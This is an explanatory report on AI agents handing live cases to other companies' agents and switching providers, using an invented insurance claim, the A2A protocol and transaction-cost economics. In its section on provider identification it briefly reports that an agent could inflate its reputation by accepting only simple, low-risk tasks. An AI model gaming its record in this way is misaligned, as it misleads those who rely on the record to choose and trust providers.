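# When machine services would hand live cases to other companies' systems and change provider without new human design

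## What it means for a machine service to hand over a live case

Delegation between machine services means passing a task from one organisation's software to another's, along with the authority to act on it and some responsibility for the result. Provider switching means replacing the receiving organisation with a different one. Companies did both long before computers, and people still usually make the arrangements. Engineers connect the two systems, lawyers write a contract and a manager approves the supplier. Since 2025, technology companies have published standards that let software find another company's system and send it work directly. Software might then also choose the company and replace it when it fails.

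The following example is invented. On Monday a driver reports that someone has dented her parked car. Her insurer's automated claims service opens a claim and passes it to an outside assessment company, along with her photographs, the terms of her policy and permission to book an inspection for up to 150 euros. On Tuesday the assessment company's system books a garage for Friday and promises the driver a courtesy car. On Wednesday it stops responding. The claims service sends two reminders, waits six hours, withdraws the permission and moves the claim to a second assessment company, whose system takes over the Friday booking and delivers an estimate. The claims service checks the estimate and approves the repair. During all this, nobody at the insurer connects a system or drafts a contract.

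The claims service is a *consequential machine service*, meaning software whose output settles or changes something that matters legally, financially or physically. A program that drafts a letter for a clerk to approve is not one, because the clerk settles the matter. The dented car is a *live case*, a matter in progress with its own facts and deadline and a person waiting on it. Each of the three companies is an *operator*, the organisation that runs a service and is responsible for it. If the estimate is wrong, the driver complains to the insurer and the insurer to the assessor.

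*Case state* is everything the second assessor needs to continue: the facts, the steps already taken, the commitments made and the permissions held. The promise of a courtesy car is the item most likely to be lost, since it may exist only in a message from the first assessor to the driver.

The *acceptance test* is how the claims service decides whether the estimate is good enough. It might compare each line with the damage in the photographs and the total with a parts price list. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe such verification as the step that turns a provisional output into a settled fact, releases payment and determines who is liable. They recommend that the delegating side split a task until every part can be checked. An estimate is easier to split into checkable parts than a judgement about who caused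 the dent. They acknowledge that even then, an error may surface long after a task counts as complete.

*New human design* is the integration, vetting, contracting and approval that people must complete before a new provider can take cases. The insurer needed none of this work on Wednesday, but its staff may have done much of it the year before, when they could have connected and contracted the second assessor as a reserve. If that happened, the switch is much less remarkable than if the software had found the second assessor by itself.

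### Delegating an outcome and calling a tool

Much of the current writing on the subject concerns agents. An agent is software built on a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, defines agents by this loop, so it excludes a model that answers a single prompt. Consequential machine services also include systems that are not agents, such as a payment system that follows fixed rules.

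An agent protocol is a published set of message formats and rules that lets agents from different organisations exchange tasks and results. One example is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. An A2A agent can publish a machine-readable description of itself, called an Agent Card, and other agents can then send it tasks and follow their progress.

Agents also use tools, and a tool call is easy to mistake for delegation. While handling the dented car, the claims service may make tool calls to look up the registration number in a vehicle database and the price of a door panel in a catalogue. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* compares A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a separate standard for connecting models to tools. It describes tools as having structured inputs and outputs, often no memory of earlier requests, and usually one reply per request. In its example of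 a car repair shop, a mechanic agent reads error codes from a diagnostic scanner, which is a tool call, and then asks a supplier's agent about a part, an exchange that may lead to an order.

An assessor that accepts a claim decides how to reach the result. It may request more photographs, send an inspector or hire one from a third company. Jones and Blount (2026) write in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that the remote agent owns its execution, and the client needs only a stable way to assign the work and follow it. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that the client sees only a card, a task number and the states the task passes through.

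Stricter instructions would remove the benefit of this freedom along with the freedom itself. According to *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, a theoretical paper on autonomous agents, a client that wants to use the contractor's local knowledge cannot specify the task fully, and a helpful contractor must often go beyond the literal request. For example, an assessor asked to inspect a dented door should also report a bent axle if they notice one behind it. But the same freedom lets the contractor do something the client never wanted.

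Tomašev and colleagues therefore include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in delegation, and distinguish it from rudimentary outsourcing that a subroutine could handle. Their criterion suits consequential services better than the duration or conversational style of the exchange, which the protocol documents emphasise. A company that spends an hour rendering a three-dimensional image of the car has no authority over the claim, whereas a bank carrying out a payment order may move the insurer's money after a single request, with a single reply.

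One company can offer both kinds of service through the same connection, so Jones and Blount distinguish them by the interaction rather than by the code behind it. A count of messages between agents will therefore mix price lookups with delegated claims. They can be told apart by what the insurer would have to recover if the other side vanished. If a lookup fails, the insurer can ask again, perhaps elsewhere, but if an assessment fails, it has to keep or cancel a booking, honour a promise and withdraw a permission.

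### Four degrees of delegation

How much work is left for people depends on how the insurer has arranged outside help. The arrangements fall into four degrees, applied here to damage assessment.

| Degree | Who chooses the assessor | What people do beforehand | What people do when the assessor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work kept in-house | No choice arises; the insurer assesses the damage itself | Build, test and supervise the insurer's own system | Repair the system or assess the car themselves |
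| Fixed link | People choose one company | Connect, vet, contract and approve that company | Repeat all of that for a successor, or take the claim back |
| Approved pool | Software chooses among companies that people have admitted | Admit each company and write the rules for choosing and switching | Nothing for this claim if another member can take it; later, review who belongs in the pool |
| Open selection | Software finds, vets and engages a company that no person has approved for it | Set limits on spending, on types of claim and on the evidence that a stranger must supply | Nothing before the new company starts; later, audit the choice and answer for it |

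People remain responsible at every degree, but when they work and what they work on change. With an approved pool, people complete the integration, vetting and contracts before a failure, so the insurer pays for a reserve assessor that it may never use. Open selection would remove that work for the individual company and leave people to write general rules, which are harder to write because people cannot know which companies the software will deal with.

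Tomašev and colleagues list four options that look similar. An agent can do a task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows fully, give it to another agent with which it has established trust, or turn to an agent it has never worked with. They distinguish the options by familiarity, whereas the table sorts arrangements by the work people have done, so the two can classify the same case differently. Choosing an assessor that no person has approved is still open selection, even if it has delivered a thousand good estimates to the insurer's software, while a newcomer with no record belongs to the approved pool once the insurer's staff have admitted it.

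Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. In the singular tier, one organisation governs every agent, as in an internal claims-processing pipeline. In the federated tier, several organisations share a framework. An open environment has no central authority. Work kept in-house corresponds to singular governance, and open selection corresponds mostly to open environments. Fixed links and approved pools both rest on rules that the parties have agreed, so the tiers barely distinguish them. But the difference between one approved company and five matters most to a driver whose assessor has stopped responding.

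In a borderline case, the insurer might join a marketplace whose staff vet every assessor and let its software choose among them, even though nobody at the insurer has read their names. This is best treated as an approved pool, because people admitted the members and the insurer accepted the admission rules. Open selection applies only when the software itself must determine whether a company is fit to receive the claim.

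Automatic choice alone does not amount to open selection either, because a person may have already drawn up the shortlist of providers. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) contrasts older services, whose addresses people configure by hand, with agents that fetch an Agent Card and decide without human review whether to use the advertised service. Yet in the process the paper describes, the user supplies one or more provider addresses with the task, and those addresses may come from a curated registry or direct configuration.

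### Switching between cases and in the middle of one

An insurer can replace its assessor by sending new claims to another one and letting the old assessor finish the claims it has. The new assessor starts each claim from the beginning, so no case state moves. Moving a half-finished claim, as in the example, is a different and harder operation. A company that advertises a change of provider within the hour may mean only that new cases will go to the new provider.

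The insurer's software cannot tell from silence alone whether the first assessor has gone out of business or is still working despite a broken connection. If it is still working, two inspectors could arrive at the garage on Friday. The software has to end the first company's authority before the second company starts. It also has to find out which commitments the first company made to people outside the exchange.

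Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegators should keep the ability to switch in the middle of a task. The triggers they list include a delegatee that stops responding or misses agreed service levels, and an intermediate result that fails a check. The response should then depend on whether anyone can undo the effects. Software may delegate the work again automatically after a reversible failure, but it should stop or call a person if the task is irreversible and the stakes are high. A missing estimate is reversible, but if the first assessor had wrongly declared the car a write-off and a scrapyard had crushed it, switching to a second assessor could not have undone the driver's loss.

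The insurer can also forward only what it holds. The inspector's notes and any half-written estimate may be on the first assessor's computers. The insurer didn't have to learn how the assessor worked, but that same lack of visibility now makes the case harder to hand over. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a standard format for checkpoints, in which the agent doing the work regularly saves a snapshot to shared storage so that a successor can resume. They offer this as an example of what protocols could add, and note that it would also require contract terms for partial payment and a way to verify how much of the task was complete.

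Restarting from the original photographs is the easier fallback, and it may be adequate for a two-day-old claim as long as someone still provides the courtesy car. It becomes less attractive as work on a case accumulates. The drawbacks of any kind of switch can also outweigh its benefit.

### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Fixed links between companies are ordinary, and people replace suppliers every day. The open questions are what conditions allow software to move work within an approved pool, or to an operator it has selected openly, without new human design, and how often either happens today. Both questions need separate answers for new cases and for cases already under way.

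Reports of progress tend not to distinguish between a protocol that permits handovers, an organisation's endorsement of that protocol, and the actual handover of a live case. Jones and Blount describe a hypothetical restaurant manager's agent that arranges an urgent ingredient order with suppliers' agents, which illustrates what the protocols permit. Ghumare's figure of more than 150 organisations that support A2A counts endorsements. Neither is evidence that one company's software has taken over a case from another's. The best proof would be matching records from the operators involved, showing when the first gave up the case, when the second accepted it and whether a person intervened in between.

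Such records are rarely public, so the answer has to come from less direct sources. Technical specifications show which messages two systems may exchange, and the law sets out which duties remain with the insurer whatever its software does. Older networks in which machines already pass cases between companies offer working examples, but their success with narrow, standardised messages may not carry over to an agent's open-ended task. Accounts of failed switches can identify what was missing, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate. In experiments, researchers can watch agents choose and hire one another under controlled conditions, usually with no real claimant waiting.

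Outsiders can count public traces. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 Agent Cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. A card is only an offer of service, and such a scan cannot detect whether anyone accepted it. The scan also misses agents that companies list only in internal registries. Payments on public blockchains are better evidence of a transaction, but a payment alone does not identify a case or show that anyone completed the work.

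Organisations can describe systems that outsiders cannot observe, but suppliers gain by sounding advanced. Consultations by a third party are somewhat less prone to this exaggeration. Reid and colleagues spoke in mid-2026 with representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that organisations rarely design their agents to coordinate, even internally. The main exception was coding systems that start several worker agents. When customer-facing systems did pass a query from one component to another, they typically made a single hand-off with the whole original context attached. The acknowledgements list ten people consulted, so the findings are a snapshot rather than a survey. They are still a reason to presume, until better records are available, that an agent's work stays in-house.

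## When handing over and switching are worth their cost

In principle, a company could buy every step of its work from outsiders. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist mainly because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces those contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This helps most when the buyer needs a service over a long period but does not yet know which of several things it will want done. The contract can then describe the service in general terms, and the buyer can decide the details later.

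The same reasoning explains what limits a company's size. As a company takes on more work, each addition is harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. In Coase's account, a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. The insurer whose assessor stopped responding would therefore keep damage assessment in-house as long as that cost less than finding, contracting and supervising someone else.

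In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) described which kinds of work a firm is likely to do better by keeping in-house. He assumed that every complex contract is incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, and that a party may abandon the spirit of cooperation when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. How much harm this does depends on the assets involved. If they are just as useful to other customers, either side can leave and a simple market contract usually works. If they are specific to one relationship, buyer and supplier depend on each other and adapting to a disturbance becomes costly. As that dependence grows, the advantage shifts towards doing the work within one firm.

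Software that an assessor has adapted to one insurer's policies creates a dependence between the two companies, unlike the assessor's generic cameras. A half-finished claim does the same on a smaller scale, because the assessor working on it has information about the car and the driver that no other company has yet.

Somebody also has to decide what an incomplete contract leaves open. In his lecture *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalled that he and Sanford Grossman began in 1983 by asking why one firm would buy another instead of dealing with it through a contract. Their answer was based on residual control rights, which are the rights to decide how to use an asset wherever the contract does not specify it. A company that buys another acquires these rights over the other's assets. In the published version of the lecture, Hart compares the rights to any other good, in that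 it is sometimes more efficient for one owner to hold them all and sometimes for several owners to divide them.

Suppose the insurer's contract does not mention the inspector's notes. The assessment company holds them, so it can decide whether to release them and could demand a high price when the insurer wants to leave. If the insurer owned the assessment company, it could take the notes. According to VoxEU, a critique by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to leave residual control rights out of nearly all his recent work. Whether or not the formal theory holds, nobody can write a contract that anticipates every relevant contingency, as Social Science Space summarises the premise.

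### What agents make cheaper

Some economists now expect agents to remove many of the costs that Coase described. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. An agent can request and compare many quotes in parallel, and it can keep several negotiations open for months because its time is less scarce than a person's. If agents become good enough at this work, Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what companies make themselves and what they buy.

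Shahidi and colleagues also describe ways the savings could disappear. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive far more applications and have to spend more on screening them. An insurer that invited bids from any assessor in the world could have the same problem. Sellers may also respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question and set aside the engineering problem of making agents reliable, which they call substantial.

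Lower coordination costs may not lead to more trade between companies, because agents could also lower the cost of organising work inside a firm (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). Software can pass information to other software almost instantly, and designers can try to build agents that don't shirk. The limits on firm size that Coase described would then weaken. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which an economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones as organisational costs fall. Williamson argued more generally that a transaction cost affects the choice between market and firm only if it differs between them. Agents therefore make outside assessors more attractive to the insurer only if they reduce the cost of using those assessors by more than they reduce the cost of assessing damage in-house.

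Other costs may hardly fall at all. Software can cheaply monitor whether an assessor has met its deadline, but checking its estimate may require another inspection. Tomašev and colleagues argue that for high-consequence tasks in critical domains, the cost of rigorous monitoring and assurance could make a human the cheaper choice. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the work of Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild distinguishes an agent that assists with a task from one that completes the transaction. He expects mistakes about what the principal wants to become much more consequential in the second case. Misreading one of twenty quotes may cost the insurer a few euros, whereas authorising the wrong repair may cost it thousands.

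Someone must also bear that loss. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, while developers are building agents to follow increasingly general instructions. They conclude that new liability rules will probably be necessary. Until such rules exist, a company that delegates to a stranger's agent takes on a risk it can't easily price.

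The optimistic argument is strongest for the cost of starting a relationship with a provider, which a company pays once. Checking and losses recur with every case, so whether agents make delegation worthwhile depends on how many cases the provider will handle and what is at stake in each.

### Which tasks suit delegation

The framework by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero lists eleven task characteristics relevant to delegation, including complexity, duration and cost. Of these, verifiability and reversibility matter most for handing over live cases.

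Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are at one extreme, and the delegating side can accept them from a stranger because it can check them itself. Open-ended research is at the other extreme and calls for a highly trusted provider or a lot of human oversight. Reversibility is how fully someone can undo the effects. For irreversible tasks, the authors recommend a "liability firebreak", a point in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask a person for new authority.

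The two characteristics are most useful together. A list of replacement parts is easy to check and correct, so the insurer can delegate it with little preparation. A payment to a garage may be easy to check but hard to recover, so the check has to come first. An opinion about who caused an accident is hard to check, but the insurer can revise it until someone acts on it. Once a provider can take steps that nobody can check or reverse, replacing it later will not help much.

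Tomašev and colleagues use the term contract-first decomposition for splitting a task until every part can be checked. The combined result can still be wrong when every part is correct, and splitting the task further does not fix this. For example, an assessor might price each of two dents accurately while nobody notices that one of them dates from an earlier accident.

Each additional piece also needs its own negotiation, contract and verification. The authors call the total the delegation overhead and infer a "complexity floor", below which a company should do the work itself. Tasks below the floor are short, predictable and of little consequence, but the authors give no figure for it. The two recommendations can conflict, because a piece small enough to check may be too small to be worth delegating.

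The framework includes several triggers for replacing a provider besides when it stops responding or fails a check. The delegating company may change or cancel the task, or need the resources for something more urgent. An outside service on which the work depends may fail or become more expensive. The provider may exceed its budget, or a security system may flag its behaviour as harmful. Replacement may also be appropriate when nothing has gone wrong, if the software has found a sufficiently better alternative. Under the framework, this comparison must include the work that a switch would waste.

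They also describe how the parties could prepare for a switch. The contract can name a backup agent, what it will be paid, and the missed deadline that transfers the task to it. Or the software can auction the task again and charge the defaulting provider any difference in price. Both mechanisms could switch too readily. A case could pass back and forth between two mediocre providers, or one failure could trigger a series of reallocations. The proposed remedies include waiting periods and fees that rise with repeated switching.

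Tomašev and colleagues did not test this proposal, so they have no evidence that the triggers would fire at the right moments or that splitting a task would prevent enough errors to justify the overhead.

### A rule for switching

Their advice to include the cost of switching can be made exact with a little arithmetic. Suppose provider B is working on a case and provider C could take it over. The delegating company needs the following quantities, all measured from the moment of decision:

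- pB is the probability that B will complete the case correctly if it continues.
- pC is the probability that C will complete it correctly after taking over.
- V is the value of a correct result to the delegating company.
- L is the loss it suffers if the result is wrong, in addition to going without V.
- F is the extra fee, meaning what C would charge minus what the company would still have to pay B.
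- H is the cost of the handover itself.
- D is the cost of the delay.
- R is the cost of re-checking B's work before C builds on it.

Leaving fees aside, staying with B is worth pB × V − (1 − pB) × L on average, and moving to C is worth pC × V − (1 − pC) × L. Subtracting one from the other gives (pC − pB)(V + L), because a correct result both earns V and avoids L. The company should switch if

(pC − pB)(V + L) > F + H + D + R.

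The rule leaves out money already spent on B, which is gone either way. It treats every result as simply right or wrong and assumes that the company cares only about averages. A company that one bad case could ruin would need a more cautious rule.

In an invented example, B has a 0.90 chance of success and C has 0.97. A correct result is worth 400 euros and a wrong one costs 2,000. The expected gain from switching is 0.07 × 2,400, or 168 euros. If the extra fee is 20 euros, the handover 60, the delay 30 and the re-checking 25, the costs total 135 euros. The company's expected net gain is 33 euros for each case it moves.

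Admitting C also takes human work. If integration, vetting, contract and approval cost 15,000 euros, the company recovers that money only after 455 switched cases. If one case in twenty needs a switch, the company has to handle 9,100 cases to get there. Part of the 15,000 euros pays for legal duties that apply to outsourcing but not to in-house work. Coase noticed a similar effect in sales taxes, which apply to exchanges between firms and so encourage companies to do more work in-house.

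The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one thing about the example.

| Situation | Expected gain per case (euros) | Cost per case (euros) | Net per case (euros) | Cases needed to recover 15,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 168 | 135 | 33 | 455 |
| C's true success rate is 0.95 | 120 | 135 | −15 | Never |
| C takes only new cases, so handover, delay and re-checking cost nothing | 168 | 20 | 148 | 102 |
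| B has failed completely, so pB is 0 | 2,328 | 135 | 2,193 | 7 |
| The company bears only 200 euros of the loss | 42 | 135 | −93 | Never |

A two-point error in the estimate of C's success rate is enough to turn a good switch into a bad one. Estimates that precise require a long record, since even after 300 completed cases, the standard error of a success rate near 0.97 is about one percentage point. Software that switched whenever the rule showed a small gain would often be reacting to noise and could move a case back and forth.

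Complete failure is a much better reason to keep a substitute ready than a modest difference in quality. But the table's estimate that C would repay the cost of admission after seven cases is too optimistic, because the company could also finish the work itself. If its own staff could do so as reliably as C for an extra 300 euros a case, using C would save 165 euros a case and repay the cost of admission after 91 cases.

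In the last row, most of the loss falls on someone other than the company, such as the driver, so the company has no financial reason to leave a provider that serves her badly. Liability rules therefore affect whether the company switches, as well as who pays afterwards.

The optimistic case for agents can also be expressed as a lower cost of admitting C. If agents reduced that cost from 15,000 to 1,500 euros, 46 switched cases would recover it. But cheaper admission would not make switching worthwhile in the second and last rows, where every switch loses money.

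### Seven conditions for switching without new human design

Software needs seven things to apply this rule and make the switch without human help. Each keeps one of the rule's costs low or makes one of its quantities possible to estimate.

1. A shared description of the case. The companies' software must attach the same meaning to each field, deadline and category, including what counts as finished. Otherwise an engineer has to write a translation for every new provider, and that work becomes an asset specific to one relationship. A common format makes most of it reusable with the next provider.

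2. A provider that can be found and identified. An estimate of pC is useful only if it describes the company that will do the work. Hadfield and Koh compare agents with people and firms, whose registered identities allow courts and credit agencies to keep track of them, and argue that equivalent systems for agents are still missing. Records of past work help, but Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An assessor that is nearly always right about scratched bumpers may be no better than B at finding a bent axle.

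3. Authority that can be passed and withdrawn. C needs permission to make bookings and spend money. B must lose that permission first. The rule leaves out the loss that would follow if both acted on the same claim. Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions that cover only the immediate task and expire with it, which would also leave less to withdraw.

4. An affordable acceptance test. Nobody can estimate how often a provider is right without a way of telling right results from wrong ones. Apart from checking the result itself, the delegating side could ask a trusted third party, demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran a program correctly, or pay several agents to judge the result and reward those in the majority. These methods have limits. A proof may establish that the assessor ran the agreed program on the photographs, but not that the photographs show all the damage. In the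 example, spending another 33 euros on checking each switched case would use up the whole benefit.

5. Portable case state. C must receive the case state in a form it can use, even if B is offline. If it cannot, the costs of handover and delay grow with every day that B works on the case, until leaving B costs more than putting up with it. In the example, that point comes when the handover costs 93 euros instead of 60.

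6. Terms, payment and liability settled beforehand. A handover is when disputes are most likely. B wants to be paid for half an estimate, and C does not want to answer for B's mistakes. The contracts cannot anticipate every dispute, but they can cover the common ones and say who decides the rest. Tomašev and colleagues suggest compensation for cancelled tasks, deposits that a provider may forfeit and an arbitration clause. In their account of liability, each company answers to the one that hired it. That works for a chain of subcontractors. It does not settle how B and C should divide the blame when C completes an estimate that B had begun wrongly.

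7. A substitute with spare capacity. A success rate of 0.97 describes C on an ordinary day. When B fails, its other customers need a substitute as well, and C may have a queue. Somebody has to pay C to keep capacity idle, or accept that delays will be longest when switching matters most.

If one condition is missing, switching is still possible, but a person has to step in, for example by phoning the garage to ask what B had booked. Open selection is especially hard because the software has to identify an unfamiliar provider, find a way to check its work and agree on liability while the case waits.

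### When many companies choose the same substitute

A serious objection to the rule is that it considers only one company at a time. If switching is easy and many insurers consult the same performance records, they will tend to rank the same provider first. The extra cases give that provider training data, which may improve it further, and Hadfield and Koh expect this feedback loop to favour concentration. Even companies that look independent may run on the same underlying AI model, in which case their errors would coincide instead of averaging out. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could lead to cascading failures.

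A reserve company adds much less protection if it shares a dependency with the main one. To use invented numbers again, suppose two assessment companies are each unavailable 3 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.09 per cent of the time. If both rely on one computing supplier that is down 2 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 2 per cent, which is more than twenty times as much and amounts to about a week every year.

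The same dependency can make a switch lose money even when the rule appears to favour it. If C tends to fail on the same cases as B, its overall success rate of 0.97 is too high to use for the case in hand. If its success rate on similar cases is only 0.93, the expected gain falls to 72 euros, well below the 135 that the switch costs.

Hadfield and Koh point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when shares lost roughly a trillion dollars in value within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the fall worse. Research they cite found that automated market makers, the programs that stand ready to buy and sell, could bear less risk than traditional ones and could not absorb the selling. The comparison with insurance claims is loose, since trading programs react to one another's prices within moments, but the crash illustrates how a reserve that is sufficient for one customer can be useless when all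 customers need it at once.

Making switching difficult would not solve the problem. A company tied to one provider fails whenever that provider does. Difficult switching can also protect large incumbents. Rothschild argues that platforms can preserve their market power by restricting how agents communicate, which keeps it hard to leave. The danger comes more from many companies choosing by the same criteria and reacting at the same time than from the ability to switch. Waiting periods would slow the reaction, and a company could reduce the risk of shared failures by admitting providers that use different models and computing suppliers.

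If the best provider that shares nothing with B has a success rate of 0.96 instead of 0.97, choosing it for the sake of diversity lowers the insurer's expected gain per switched case by 24 euros, from 33 euros to 9. The insurer would pay for this itself, but part of the benefit, a shorter queue at the most popular provider, would go to its competitors.

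## What agent protocols provide and what they leave out

A2A comes closest of the published specifications to covering the insurer's switch, because it is designed for agents that belong to different organisations and do not expose their internal workings. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026 and 1.1 as a release candidate.

### From the Agent Card to the estimate

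An exchange begins with the assessor's Agent Card. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets software that has the assessor's web domain fetch the card from a fixed address there. The software can also query a registry or use an address an engineer has entered by hand. The card gives the agent's name, a description of each skill, the addresses where the agent accepts requests and, if the agent requires a login, the login methods it accepts.

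Each address comes with a message format and a protocol version. The insurer's software goes down the list and uses the first entry it supports. It must also state the protocol version it is using with every request, because the assessor will treat a missing version number as 0.3. Older versions are still in service. Vectara, a company whose platform runs agents, describes version 0.3 on its reference page, *A2A Protocol*. An assessor can list several versions so that clients using any of them can connect.

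Next, the insurer's software logs in. The card specifies the method, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies the customer) or OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access. The A2A specification leaves how the client obtains its credential to an "out-of-band" process, meaning one outside the protocol, which could be an automatic sign-up page or a month of correspondence between two security departments. According to the project's own announcement, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), agents can read each other's cards and delegate tasks "without manual intervention". That is plausible once both sides have their credentials, but somebody may still have to open an account with a new assessor.

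The software then sends a message with the photographs as files, the policy terms as structured data and the request itself as text. The assessor can answer directly or open a task, which has its own number and can run for days, as a damage assessment requires. The specification is inconsistent about when the send operation returns. One passage requires it to return at once, while another makes the client wait by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare follows the second reading and considers this default the most likely cause of calls that time out. An insurer that expects its estimate on Friday should therefore explicitly request an immediate reply.

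A new task starts as submitted or working. It can pause because the assessor needs more information ("input required") or permission ("auth required"). It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. An assessor may reject a task at the start, or later if it can't or won't continue. The insurer's software can follow the task by checking its state at intervals, keeping a connection open, or registering a web address to which the assessor sends updates.

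Any rule for switching providers depends on these states, and not every provider reports them accurately. The specification requires an agent to behave the same way in every message format it offers. Yet Corti, a healthcare AI company, documents that its service reports both "rejected" and "auth required" as "failed" in one of its two formats and gives the reason only in an accompanying message. Software that switched providers whenever a task was marked "failed" would drop a provider that was only waiting for permission.

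The finished estimate arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. Messages are for requests, questions and progress reports. The difference matters when a provider disappears.

### Moving the claim to a second assessor

Version 1.0 of A2A defines eleven operations, none of which transfers a task from one company to another. To make the switch, the insurer's software therefore has to combine operations meant for other purposes.

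| Stage | A2A exchange | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the first assessor | "Get task" returns the current state, any artifacts and some of the message history | No answer, or a history that lacks the important messages |
| Stop the first assessor | "Cancel task" | The assessor has already finished, cannot stop at this stage or does not answer |
| Put the case together | None; the insurer's software collects what it has received | Bookings and promises that never reached the insurer are missing |
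| Engage the second assessor | "Send message", to which the second assessor replies with a task of its own | It rejects the task or asks for something that only the first assessor has |
| Receive the estimate | An artifact arrives and the task becomes "completed" | The estimate is wrong |

Cancellation is the weakest step because the assessor's system will try to stop the task, but the specification does not guarantee success. The insurer's software should read the reply before it contacts anyone else, since if the task has already been completed, the insurer has its estimate and no reason to switch. Some connections may not offer cancellation. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* lists only methods for fetching the card, sending a message and opening a stream.

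In the dented-car example, the first assessor has stopped answering, so the cancellation request gets no reply either. The assessor may still be working, so the insurer has to find another way to stop it from using its authority, such as blocking the account that pays the garage.

A successful cancellation can also keep later news from reaching the client. Under Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a client should expect no more updates on a task it has cancelled. If the garage tells the first assessor an hour later that Friday's appointment is confirmed, the assessor no longer has an open task through which to tell the client.

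The second assessor opens a new task with a new number, because in A2A only the receiving side can create one. A message can refer to earlier tasks by number. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* describes this method for follow-up requests, since a task that has ended cannot restart. But the numbers help only an agent that can look them up, and the second assessor has no access to the first one's records. So the insurer's claim number has to connect the two tasks, in a field both assessors understand.

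The insurer can easily pass on the photographs and the policy terms because it sent them to the first assessor. The steps taken are harder to pass on. The insurer can request the message history, but the assessor decides which messages to keep in it, and a client that loses its connection may miss updates. For this reason, the A2A Protocol specification forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information. A promise of a courtesy car may be lost if the assessor mentioned it only in a progress message on Tuesday, and a promise made by telephone may not be in the messages at all. The half-written estimate stays with the first assessor unless the assessor has released a partial version.

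The permission to spend 150 euros should not carry over, because the insurer granted it to the first assessor. Cancelling the task does not revoke the permission, so the insurer has to withdraw it through whatever system issued it and then grant a new one.

A2A allows a better arrangement but does not require it. An assessor can deliver an artifact in instalments while a task is running, so the insurer could require one that serves as a log, to which the assessor adds every booking, promise and payment as it makes them. With a copy of each entry on its own computers, the insurer could brief a successor even if the first assessor never came back. This would be a simple version of the checkpoints that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. It would work only if the assessor wrote its entries promptly and the companies had agreed on what an entry should contain.

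### When the first assessor has already acted

Suppose the insurer's software sends the claim and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The software cannot determine whether the assessor received the message. If it sends the claim again, the assessor may book two inspections. Engineers prevent this by making the operation *idempotent*, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The assessor recognises the second message as a repeat by its identifier and returns the task it has already opened.

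In A2A, looking up a task and cancelling it are idempotent, but the specification makes idempotency optional for sending a message, the operation that starts work. In a hypothetical case, an insurer that sends 10,000 claims a month and loses one reply in 200 would have to retry 50 claims, and each retry could produce a second inspection.

Version 1.0 reduces the risk by letting a client list its tasks at an assessor, so software that has lost a reply can look for the task before trying again. As Ghumare points out, a client that lost its task numbers under earlier versions had lost the work. *A2A Agent Task*, documentation from the software vendor Datalite, describes a stricter approach. Datalite's system may send work to an outside agent only after an onboarding test has repeated an identical message and shown that the agent handles it idempotently. The test is sensible, but it adds to the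 vetting that must be finished before a provider can take cases.

None of this prevents duplicate bookings across companies. The second assessor hasn't seen the first one's messages, so it will book another inspection. Only the garage receives both requests. If both assessors quote the insurer's claim number and the garage accepts one inspection per claim, it will match the second request to the Friday booking instead of creating another. This safeguard depends on the garage, which may not use A2A.

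By the time of the switch, the first assessor may have taken steps that nobody can erase. A *compensating action* offsets such a step, for instance by cancelling a booking or refunding a payment. If the first assessor has paid the garage a 50-euro deposit, the insurer can ask for it back or count it towards the bill. But a correction may come too late if the assessor has wrongly told the driver that her policy covers a repair, because she may already have ordered the work.

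The order of steps matters because a compensating action can itself fail. The software should stop the old provider from doing anything new, then establish what that provider has already done, before deciding which effects to keep and which to offset. It also needs a rule for late results, such as an estimate that the first assessor sends on Thursday. A2A has operations for requesting a cancellation and looking up a task, but none for offsetting an effect or refusing a late result. The logbook could help by recording the garage's cancellation deadline and fee beside each booking.

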